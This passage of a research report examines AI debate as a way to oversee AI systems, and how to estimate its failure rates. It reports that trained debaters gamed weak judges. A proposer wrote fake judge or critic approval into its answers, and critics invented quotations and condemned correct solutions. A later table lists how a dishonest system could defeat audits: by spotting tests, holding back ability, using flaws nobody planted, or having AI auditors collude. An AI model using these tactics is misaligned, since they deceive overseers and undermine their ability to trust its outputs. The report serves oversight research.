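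The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also depends on which questions count toward the share. If ε is 1 percent of the questions people normally answer, trained debaters might steer toward unusual questions that together make up no more than that 1 percent. The attacker could then overrule the judge on every leaf of a sound argument. Measuring the share among the questions that debates produce avoids this, but requires knowing that judges are reliable on those questions.

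*Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, describes how human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

### Removing the estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspected that an average-case analysis was necessary. Three months after their revision, Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, published a worst-case guarantee for the same class of stable arguments. Their protocol replaces the estimator with a challenger that picks subclaims by sensitivity.

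This closes the gap between proving that a good estimator exists and finding one through training, because the challenger's strategy is an explicit calculation. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas a good estimator has to adapt to its particular prover. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable as a result.

The work required still grows as ρ^d, and no protocol that can learn people's judgments only by asking them can do better. In other areas of computer science, verifiers avoid such limits by using the internal workings of the computation they check. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgment, because it would mean reading the code that implements that judgment. They leave open whether protocols could avoid the limit another way, or by using the challenger's ability to solve the same problems as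 the prover. Their own protocol doesn't require the challenger to have that ability.

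## Which way the errors fall when models are trained to debate

The theorems describe debaters that have already learned to play well. Real debaters have to learn from an imperfect judge's verdicts, and they can earn more reward either by being right more often or by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which researchers call judge hacking. In training runs from 2026, whether the judge accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones depended largely on which model was hacking it. A proposer trained without an opponent learned to make the judge accept wrong answers, while a critic trained against a proposer learned to make it reject right ones.

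The proposer's answers often improved anyway. Proposal accuracy (the share of those answers that are correct) can rise while judge accuracy (the share of verdicts that are correct) falls. Developers who use debate only for training care mostly about proposal accuracy, because after training they keep only the proposer's first answer.

### A critic that condemned every solution

In July 2026 a small research team trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weights model, to play both sides of a debate about competition mathematics. The proposer solved a problem and the critic attacked the solution. In a longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke last. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the solution. The critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even if the solution was correct.

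The team also trained one proposer without a critic and another on the true answers. Proposal accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run, and both versions of debate finished between these two baselines. But after about 50 training steps of the longer version, the judge's verdicts became much worse, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version, it often began by calling the solution correct, leaving the proposer nothing to rebut, then attacked the solution in its closing turn. The researchers blamed the critic's one-sided reward and the advantage of speaking last. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, false rejections rose more slowly.

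If both sides gave their closing statements simultaneously, the critic would no longer have the last word. Penalizing objections that the proposer can show are spurious would make bluffing riskier. Even with both changes, the critic might find another way to mislead the judge.

The experiment is preliminary because its results come from a single random seed and the team spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also reports that Qwen3-30B had largely mastered these problems before training, which is probably why the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning to solve familiar problems in fewer tokens.

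### Debate training at Google DeepMind

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, used harder problems, which its model had not yet mastered. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to be both proposer and critic, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the proposer's final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times on each answer. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

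| Source of the proposer's reward | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6 percent |
| AI judge, after a critique | 74.7 percent |
| True answers | 77.3 percent |

Debate added 2.1 percentage points, about 45 percent of the 4.7-point gap between training on the judge and training on true answers. The 45 percent estimate is uncertain because there was only one run with true answers. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the same gain would have been 37 or 57 percent of the gap.

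The results after the peak matter more, because developers who lack true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. They need a method whose accuracy doesn't fall if they train too long. Without a critic, accuracy fell after the peak while the proposer's reward kept rising, so the judge was accepting more wrong answers. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

The lone proposer had learned to write the judge's verdict into its own solutions. When training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of its solutions contained passages that impersonated the judge or a critic. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters could be typed after lunch. The proposer answered 128 and added an imaginary critic who "can't find flaws", and the judge accepted the answer.

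The correct answer is 704. The proposer assumed that the secretary types the ninth letter first after lunch, but the secretary may have typed it before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. A critic could have explained this mistake in one sentence.

Critics did learn to find mistakes like this one. They pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing. They also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers, which occasionally won them a few votes. Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was correct. Later they rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because conceding lowered their reward.

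These results depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew long, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words on the visible critique prevented the collapse. The critic could still reason privately at any length. At 150 words, critics used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, but proposal accuracy stayed stable.

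According to the post that accompanies *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer must write a solution that withstands any attack. The team accepts that a critic may lie, as long as the proposer's first answer improves. A limit that keeps critics from bluffing at length also keeps them from explaining a subtle error, so it may prevent many false rejections but cause some false acceptances.

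A further experiment weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Allowing the proposer a rebuttal raised proposal accuracy nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal, although the proposer also learned to write in capitals and accuse the critic.

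The team also instructed both debaters to mislead this weakened judge. The proposer soon ignored the instruction and solved the problems, probably because correct solutions were easier to defend. The critic kept inventing errors, which the judge still believed. The judge's verdicts were worse than with ordinary instructions, but proposal accuracy peaked at about the same level.

### Why proposals can improve while verdicts get worse

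Suppose the judge accepts a correct solution with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. The proposer makes several attempts at the same problem, and a share p of them is correct. A common training method, which the July team used, compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group. If acceptance pays 1 and rejection pays 0, that average is pa + (1 − p)b. A correct attempt therefore beats the average by

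a − [pa + (1 − p)b] = (1 − p)(a − b)

and a wrong attempt falls short of it by p(a − b). The push toward correct solutions depends on a − b, which is Youden's J. If 80 percent of the attempts are correct, four judges compare as follows:

| Correct solutions accepted (a) | Wrong solutions accepted (b) | a − b | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 45 percent | 50 points | 87 percent |
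| 50 percent | 0 percent | 50 points | 60 percent |
| 2 percent | 0 percent | 2 points | 22 percent |
| 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 points | 20 percent |

The first two judges push the proposer toward correct solutions equally hard, although the second is wrong far more often. If a critic makes the judge harsher on every solution by the same amount, all the rewards in a group fall equally, and comparing each reward with the group average cancels the change. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, makes the more general point that the proposer can improve even if the judge doesn't become more accurate, as long as the verdicts remain informative on average.

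The cancellation stops helping when the judge accepts hardly any solutions. If every attempt in a group receives the same reward, none is above average and the proposer learns nothing from the group. With eight attempts per group, the second judge rejects all eight in about 1.7 percent of groups, the third does so in 88 percent, and the fourth gives no signal.

A missing signal explains why accuracy would stop rising, but not why it would collapse. One possible cause is that the few solutions that survive are more often wrong than right, in which case b exceeds a and training rewards mistakes. Google DeepMind's debaters also shared one set of weights, so learning to write overpowering critiques could have damaged the model's ability to solve problems. The preliminary runs do not show which of these happened.

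Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptances do more harm in training than false rejections, because accepting a mistake rewards the model for flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct solution only withholds a reward. The formula weights the two errors equally, since an increase of ten percentage points in either lowers a − b by ten points.

If the proposer discovers a kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts, it will produce more of them, so false acceptances spread. False rejections tend to shrink, because a proposer whose correct solutions keep failing gains by writing them more carefully, for instance by skipping fewer steps. But false rejections can grow if the critic learns faster than the proposer, which seems to have happened in the runs without a word limit.

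Critics without debate training did not show the same bias. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that it reduced false acceptances as a share of all verdicts by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections stayed roughly flat. Those critics could agree with a solution and got no reward for having it rejected.

### Does the critic have to learn?

Arcadia Alignment studied the two debaters separately by replacing training with a search for the most convincing outputs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one. In debates with a rebuttal, it also wrote 20 replies to each critique. For each question, that took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

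The method, called best-of-n, draws n solutions at random from the pool and keeps the one the judge rates highest. If a pool contains N solutions and r is a solution's rank, counted from the bottom, the method selects it with probability

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top-rated solution is selected 18 percent of the time, and one of the ten best is selected 89 percent of the time. The researchers selected critiques the same way, but kept those that most lowered the judge's estimate. They could then strengthen either debater without changing the other.

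On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy, and a rebuttal raised it further. Debate also helped on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. On both benchmarks, debate did better than giving the proposer a comparable amount of extra thinking.

Proofs in Lean were an exception. A critic helped, but adding a rebuttal made the judge more approving and the selected proofs less accurate. The judge had to decide whether a proof was valid without running Lean, and the rebuttal gave the proposer the last word, so confident but false defenses may have succeeded, although Arcadia Alignment did not establish the cause. The last word can evidently lead to false acceptance as well as false rejection, depending on who has it.

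Selecting the strongest critiques instead of using ordinary ones made no measurable difference to proposal accuracy. The researchers call this result inconclusive because their estimates became noisier as they relied on fewer critiques, and the proposer may not yet have been under enough pressure to exploit an ordinary critic. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's estimates over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest one added little except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

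In Google DeepMind's preliminary experiments, by contrast, critics that did not learn performed no better than having no critic, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concludes that the two sides must train together. The findings may be compatible, because a fixed critic could be enough under light optimization but fail under heavy optimization. Best-of-n only chooses among answers the model already writes to a single question, whereas a proposer in a long training run can discover a fixed critic's blind spot and exploit it on every problem.

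One LiveCodeBench transcript shows how a debate can reach the right verdict through a wrong argument. A program used a made-up formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network. In the simplest test, a walk that starts in the middle of a line of three points, the formula gives six. The critique that completely persuaded the judge said the true number was four, which is also incorrect.

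The correct number is five, because the walk takes one move to reach an end and four more on average to reach the other. The critic was right to reject the formula, and the verdict would train the proposer in the right direction, but a person who relied on the critique itself would have learned a false number.

### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in a version of prover-estimator debate, the protocol meant to remove the reward for hiding a flaw. The prover and the estimator both began as copies of a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters. They debated multiple-choice questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset, and larger AI models judged the claims at the leaves. The estimator trained after every batch of debates to improve its Brier score, and the prover trained after every fifth batch.

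Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave each subclaim a probability near 50 percent, although it had access to the passage.

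Guan and Hou describe the outcome as degenerate strategies that either exploit the estimator's weaknesses or stop conveying information. Their measurements support the second description better than the first, because the prover's behavior hardly changed during training. The smallest prover trained for at most 100 rounds and was updated every fifth round, so it received at most 20 updates.

They also call the failure structural, a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can find, and say it is not merely a matter of scale. Yet they list small models, shallow debates and weak supervision of the subclaims among the likely causes. Their game also differed from the theorem's, because they trained the estimator to be calibrated, whereas the theorem's estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

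An experiment on a model this small can show that the right incentives alone do not teach a debater to split a claim sensibly. As Guan and Hou recommend, developers probably have to establish that skill and a reasonably calibrated estimator before the game can reward honesty. The experiment cannot show whether capable debaters would become honest under the protocol. It also provides almost no evidence about obfuscation, because Guan and Hou did not measure it and a prover that cannot connect a subclaim to its claim cannot build a long, coherent argument with one hidden flaw.

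### Bluffs and hidden flaws

Most false rejections in these experiments happened because the critic persuaded the judge of a flaw that did not exist. A careful judge could have caught this by looking up a quotation or redoing a step. An obfuscated argument does contain a flaw, and the danger is that the judge will accept the argument.

Competition mathematics also leaves little room for obfuscation, because solutions are short and a capable critic can work out the answer itself. Google DeepMind trained a critic with true answers, and the critic learned to tell whether solutions were correct reasonably well. It improved only slowly when the team instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth.

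That resembles the position of an honest debater who knows that an argument is wrong but cannot show it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that a noisy or stubborn judge was the reason, but the team did not examine these transcripts in detail. The rules may also have contributed, because the judge had to rule on the final answer. A solution with a false step can still end in the right answer, so finding a false step did not guarantee the critic a win.

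Some of the critics' behavior is relevant to one half of the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a critic complains of a flaw that nobody has located. One of Google DeepMind's prompts said that if the critic found no mistake, it should not call the solution correct, since it might have missed one, and should instead direct the judge to the part that most needed checking. In one debate, the critic directed the judge to a derivative that was correct. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard, and even the weakened judge accepted the solution.

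The judge could reach that verdict because the step was short. In an argument with thousands of steps, the same complaint could block an honest proposer. These experiments therefore support the worry about completeness more than the worry that the judge will miss hidden flaws.

One LiveCodeBench question came closer to being an example of a hidden flaw. An incorrect program searched for the cheapest mix of two machines using a method that is reliable only when costs fall steadily and then rise steadily. The critic correctly flagged this step as suspect, but the program gave the right answer on every example the critic tried. The critic could argue only that some other input would probably break the program.

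The flaw was not fully obfuscated, since the critic could identify which step to doubt. But the critic could not demonstrate the flaw, and selecting more persuasive critiques on this question made the chosen solutions less accurate. On the five questions where stronger critiques helped, the critic could compute a counterexample. Six questions are too few to establish a pattern, but if this one holds more widely, training critics harder would improve accuracy where flaws are easy to demonstrate and reduce it where they are not.

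## Estimating how often debate fails when failures are hard to see

Hidden test cases revealed that the two-machine program was wrong, although the critic could not demonstrate the flaw. People who use debate on questions they cannot answer have no such tests. If they count only the mistakes that somebody later notices, they will miss most obfuscated arguments because, as Barnes and Christiano observed, almost every step that anyone checks is correct. In the earlier argument with one false leaf among 1,024, an auditor who rechecks 50 random leaves has about a 5 percent chance of finding the false one. If judges had accepted 60 such arguments and the auditor checked each one this way, the auditor would expect to catch about three.

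### Questions with hidden answers

The most direct test uses questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a wrong answer in each of 300 debates, and the judge never accepts it. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of seeing no failures would be

(1 − p)^300

The probability of seeing no failures is 5 percent when p is 0.99 percent. If the failure rate were above about 1 percent, at least 95 percent of such experiments would produce at least one failure, so the experimenters can be 95 percent confident that the rate is lower. As a rule of thumb, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate after n debates without a failure is 3/n.

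| Failure rate to rule out | Debates without a failure needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 |

The limit applies only to the kind of questions tested, that judge, and a debater that argues the same way. The calculation also treats the debates as independent. Ten debates on each of 30 questions would provide less evidence than one debate on each of 300 questions, because debates on the same question tend to fail together.

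A bad argument can also go unnoticed when its answer is right. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives the example of a problem meant to test mathematical analysis. A model can solve it by bisection, which means repeatedly halving an interval to close in on the answer. Every step is correct, so checking for wrong steps doesn't reveal that the model has done none of the analysis. Similarly, a debate test counts a success whenever the judge accepts a true claim, even if the judge would have accepted a false one for the same reason.

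### Planted flaws

Another approach is to measure how much an audit misses. Suppose auditors review 1,000 accepted claims and find that three are false. Experimenters also slip 50 obfuscated arguments, whose flaws they know, into the auditors' workload, and the auditors catch ten of them. If the auditors catch real failures at the same 20 percent rate, the estimated number of failures is

3 / 0.2 = 15

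Twelve of these are still undiscovered.

This estimate is rough. Catching ten of 50 planted arguments is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 10 to 34 percent, which puts the estimate between 9 and 30 failures. Chance also affects how many real failures are found. Even if the catch rate were exactly 20 percent, finding three would be compatible with a total of about 3 to 44.

The error is larger if the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones. Suppose the 1,000 claims include 15 failures with ordinary flaws, of which the auditors catch 20 percent, and 100 with obfuscated flaws, of which they catch 0.1 percent. They will find about three failures and again estimate 15, when the true number is 115.

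The planted arguments therefore have to be truly obfuscated. Experimenters can ensure this with debates like the one about RSA-2048, by multiplying two secret primes and giving the debaters only the product. The experimenters then know which interval contains a factor, but the debaters cannot find out. Experimenters can create as many test cases as they want this way, though auditors may perform quite differently on arguments about physics than on factoring puzzles.

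Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used more natural material, competition programs, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. One model tried to hide a backdoor in a program, and another reviewed the code. The altered program had to pass the original tests but give a wrong output on an input the first model chose, which proved the flaw was real. More capable models produced working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape the reviewer. Many of the backdoors were obvious to people, since they only had to pass automated tests, so the catch rate probably overstates how well the reviewers would do on subtle flaws.

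Experimenters can also collect errors that people made by accident. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses mathematics papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors later corrected a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition. Even with eight attempts per paper, AI verifiers missed roughly 40 percent of the known errors. They also reported several errors per paper that matched none of the known ones, and some of these may have been real.

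An auditor who used the resulting catch rate of about 60 percent and discovered three failures would estimate that there were five in total. But that rate is based on errors that somebody eventually found. Errors that nobody has found are probably harder to catch, and obfuscated arguments are more like these.

An audit's results also depend on which kinds of flaws it tests. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) classifies the flawed proofs that AI verifiers wrongly accepted. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, accepted 112 flawed proofs. The main problem was an unjustified logical leap in 51 of them and a calculation error in 15. These counts partly reflect how common each kind of flaw was in the benchmark, so they are not catch rates. Still, an audit that planted only calculation errors would reveal little about how often reviewers miss logical leaps, which were the main problem in nearly half of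 the flawed proofs this verifier accepted.

### Comparing two auditors

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking some of the animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the number of mistakes, and it needs no planted examples.

Suppose one auditor finds 20 failures and another finds 15, with ten in common. The first auditor found ten of the second's 15, or two thirds. If the first auditor finds two thirds of all failures, the 20 they found imply a total of

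20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different failures, so about five remain.

The calculation assumes that a failure found by one auditor is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Obfuscated arguments violate this assumption. Suppose there are 100 failures, of which 30 are visible and 70 are too well hidden for either auditor to have any real chance of finding them. If the auditors find two thirds and one half of the visible ones, they will again report about 20 and 15, with ten in common. They will estimate that there are 30 failures in total and have no evidence of the other 70.

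False alarms push the estimate in the other direction. If each auditor also reports five failures that didn't happen, and none of these overlap, the counts become 25 and 20 with ten in common, and the estimate rises to 50. So someone has to confirm the reported failures before comparing them.

Two auditors can agree closely and still leave the number of failures uncertain, as some published figures show. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, AI auditors checked 300 solutions for shortcuts such as the bisection. Gemini flagged 26.4 percent and Claude 25.8 percent, and their level of agreement implies an overlap of about 67 solutions. Capture-recapture would estimate that about 91 solutions contained shortcuts, only two more than the 89 that at least one of them flagged. Yet *Right Answer, Wrong Method* treats its counts as a lower limit, because auditors miss shortcuts on problems beyond their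 own ability. GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4 percent of the same solutions, apparently because it interpreted stricter instructions as permission to flag more.

AI judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a judge model called Jev was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three stronger language models matched Jev's answer in 82 of them. Some of the reference labels may be wrong, which would overstate how often the judges err together. *SLMJury* (2026) tested ten panels of three small models. The best panel was right 89.61 percent of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 89.55 percent, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

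Panels of models that make less similar errors might do better, but *SLMJury* points out that choosing such panels requires knowing which cases each model gets wrong. It may be easier to vary the method than the model. One auditor could read the argument while another works out the answer without seeing the argument. The second auditor could discover that the conclusion is false without finding the flaw.

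### Extrapolating from weaker models

None of these methods directly measures how debate will perform with future models. To estimate this, Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had models play four games in which one side, the guard, tries to catch or stop the other. One of the games was debate, with the judge as the guard.

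They rated the players with Elo scores, which chess federations use. A guard rated D points below its opponent wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

When two sides have equal ratings, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and a side rated 400 points lower has a 9 percent chance. In each game, every model got one rating as a guard and another as an opponent. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. The lines can level off where a model is too weak to play at all or already plays as well as possible.

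On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. On BoolQ, another question set, the ability of the judges and debaters made little difference.

The researchers extended the trends to nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the success probabilities multiply. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of steps, the estimates were:

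| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 percent |
| Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer | 13.5 percent |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0 percent |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a simulated crisis | 9.4 percent |

The estimate for debate is only 1.7 percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Debate appears to be far ahead of the other games because a random player almost never wins those.

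Engels and colleagues also acknowledge as limitations that their experiments relied on instructions to make models deceptive and that their calculation treats the steps of nested oversight as independent. The flat trend for debaters may mean that greater ability doesn't help them mislead judges, or that none of them found an effective dishonest strategy. If a later model learned to produce obfuscated arguments, its performance could rise abruptly in a way that a line fitted to earlier models would not predict.

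### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A test with no failures can still contain information about rare ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled many outputs for the same query and measured how often a model did something it shouldn't, which they call the elicitation probability. A query may have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 even though the first answer looks fine.

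They found that if p is the highest of these probabilities expected among n queries, then −log p falls roughly as a power of n, so p grows as n increases. The method fits this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extends it to larger n.

Applied to debate, p would be the share of repeated debates on one question in which the judge accepts the false answer. Suppose the worst of 100 questions typically has a failure rate of 0.1 percent and the worst of 1,000 has 1 percent. The natural logarithm of the rate goes from −6.9 to −4.6, so it shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in questions. Continuing the pattern gives:

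| Number of questions | Failure rate expected on the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 percent |
| 1,000 | 1 percent |
| 10,000 | 4.6 percent |
| 100,000 | 13 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 26 percent |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get dangerous chemical and biological information from AI models. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time and underestimated it 34 percent of the time. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution underestimated it 72 percent of the time. Many low-risk queries can also add up to a high combined risk. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent.

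To apply this method to debate, experimenters would have to run several thousand debates on a single question to measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Jones and colleagues avoided much of this sampling by calculating the probability of a particular output directly. They could also recognize the behavior automatically, for example by a keyword in the output. No keyword identifies an obfuscated argument, so a forecast for debate has to start from questions with known answers.

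It also requires rare failures to be extreme versions of milder, more common ones. Suppose one question in 50,000 allows an obfuscated argument that always fools the judge, while ordinary failures follow the pattern in the table. A test with 1,000 questions has a 2 percent chance of including such a question. Real use with 100,000 questions would include two on average, but nobody could predict them from the ten worst test questions.

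### Assumptions that a dishonest system can break

These estimates can be wrong by accident, but a system that wants to hide its failures can also make them wrong on purpose.

| Method | What it assumes | How a dishonest system can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | Debaters argue in tests as they do in real use | It recognizes test questions and argues honestly on them |
| Planted flaws | Auditors catch real flaws as often as planted ones | It uses kinds of flaws that nobody planted |
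| Two auditors | Their findings are independent | AI auditors coordinate what they report |
| Capability trends | Stronger models continue the trend | It holds back until it is capable enough, or learns a new strategy |
| Forecasts from near misses | Test queries resemble those in real use, and nobody adapts | It steers toward questions that were not in the test |

These estimates can be much too low when the auditors are AI systems. An auditor that recognized planted flaws could report all 50 of them but only the three most obvious real failures. Its apparent catch rate would be 100 percent, and the estimate would drop from 15 to three. Two colluding auditors could each report the same ten failures, so the estimated total would be 10 × 10 / 10 = 10, with none left to find.

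A dishonest system can also cheat only rarely. If it uses an obfuscated argument in one debate in 1,000, it has a 74 percent chance of getting through 300 tests without using one, but in 100,000 debates it will use about 100. In its call for research, *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute asks for tests of whether models can carry out attacks at such low rates, and for studies of collusion, in which an AI monitor deliberately lets another system's attacks through.

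People can protect the test with hidden answers by choosing the questions after the debates, because the debater cannot recognize a test question that nobody has picked yet. They would draw 300 claims at random from real use and pay experts to settle each one, however long that takes. If the experts find no false claims, the limit of 1 percent applies to the claims that people actually accepted. Any claim the experts can't settle has to count as a possible failure. If 15 claims were unsettled, for example, the experts could no longer rule out a failure rate of 5 percent.

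### The dispute over experimental standards

In 2025 comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving said that later experiments had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem" of obfuscation. In statistics, an experiment's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. If obfuscated arguments raised the failure rate from 2 to 3 percent, an experiment would need about 3,800 debates in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Running more debates would not help if the debaters never tried to obfuscate.

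Barnes preferred experiments with well-informed and well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question. Success would mean that debate finds the correct answer "with very high reliability", not that it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Barnes argued that looking for a significant margin requires many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed that Barnes's own experiments had held to a higher standard than some of the later ones.

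Carro and colleagues' study of human judges illustrates the difference between the two standards. Debate improved the judges' accuracy by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.028), but they still got 42 percent of the questions wrong afterwards.

Researchers also disagree about the baseline. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes measuring how much a protocol favors truthful agents over deceptive ones. This measure is equivalent to the judge's accuracy in a debate with simultaneous arguments, but not in consultancy. The paper concludes that earlier experiments compared debate with consultancy incorrectly.

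A small number of thorough debates can quickly show that a protocol is unreliable. If a protocol gave the right answer 90 percent of the time, the chance of five or more failures in ten debates would be under 0.2 percent, so five failures would be strong evidence that it is less reliable than that. Confirming high reliability takes much longer. A team that completed one thorough debate a day would need about ten months without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, and more than eight years to rule out 0.1 percent. The experiments Barnes describes are therefore well suited to finding out whether obfuscation is a problem, but they could not by themselves show that it is rare.

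How rare it must be depends on how often people rely on debate for decisions in which one failure would be disastrous. Engels and colleagues give a formula for a process that must never fail. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of having had no failure falls to one half after

ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p)

uses. That is about 69 uses for a failure rate of 1 percent and 693 for 0.1 percent.

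### No dataset yet tests obfuscation directly

UK AISI wants researchers to build a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully obfuscate. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published one, so there are no results from such a test. Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation in their training runs. They recommend first getting training to work on ordinary questions, then adding a benchmark with hidden flaws, deep trees and claims that are much harder to check than to make.

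Existing benchmarks for errors in proofs come closest to measuring how often debate fails. But in those tests a verifier reads a finished proof, and nobody defends it or tries to make its flaws harder to find, so the results can't show how often a dishonest debater would win.

UK AISI also wants a benchmark for research advice, which has no single correct answer. The benchmark's scores should not simply rise as models improve on tasks that computers can check, because a higher score might then mean only that the model had become more capable, not that people had become better at supervising it. Jacob Pfau's proposed questions about textbook proofs are meant to stand in for such advice while having definite answers. In a separate call for research on human debate, UK AISI asks for small trial studies to help design later experiments, and cites the 2020 discovery of obfuscated arguments as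 an example of what such studies can find.

### From checkable to uncheckable questions

Nearly all the measured failure rates come from questions with checkable answers, but debate is most needed when nobody can check the answer. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used competition mathematics largely because the known answers made it possible to measure accuracy.

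Results may be worse elsewhere. The paper warns that without an objective answer, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones. Longer arguments also leave more room for obfuscation than these short solutions did.

However, the mathematics experiments may have been harder than other tasks in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, which might require solving the whole problem even after spotting a flaw. A judge who only had to decide whether an argument was sound could stop at the first serious mistake.

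Pfau is fairly optimistic that models will generalize usefully from checkable tasks to less checkable ones, and says experience with current models already gives strong reason to expect this. For him, the practical question is how much it would cost to make this generalization more reliable through debate training. Elasky and colleagues are more cautious about their own results on code and puzzles, and call transfer to less checkable tasks a hypothesis that needs further work.

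Their results suggest checking two conditions before using debate on a new kind of task. In their experiments, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely repeating them. Both conditions held for three pairs of models and failed for the other two. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and comparing the critic with the judge still requires some questions with known answers. But reviewers can read the transcripts to see whether judges check objections, without knowing the right answer. In prover-estimator debate, the prover's payoff can also reveal problems without known answers, though a normal payoff doesn't rule them out.

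For tasks without known answers, Google DeepMind's team suggests training with a small model as judge and treating a more powerful model's judgments as correct. This would reveal mistakes that the powerful judge can recognize. But it would miss obfuscated arguments that fool both judges, and the stronger judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* repeated nearly all of the confident errors they were given.

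Some questions can't be settled now but can be later, when a forecast comes true or fails, a proposed experiment gives a result, or mathematicians find an error in a published proof. Researchers could hold debates on such questions today, record the verdicts and compare them with the answers when they arrive. This would test debate on problems that nobody could settle at the time. It would leave out questions that never get an answer, where obfuscated arguments may go unrefuted longest.

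UK AISI expects to combine measured failure rates with theoretical guarantees, and to use experiments to test whether the theory applies to real models. For debate, these experiments would test the assumptions behind a guarantee, such as whether debaters can find stable arguments and how often judges are wrong about a single leaf. Researchers can often measure these things on small pieces of an argument even when they cannot check its conclusion.

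## What partial assurance is worth in practice

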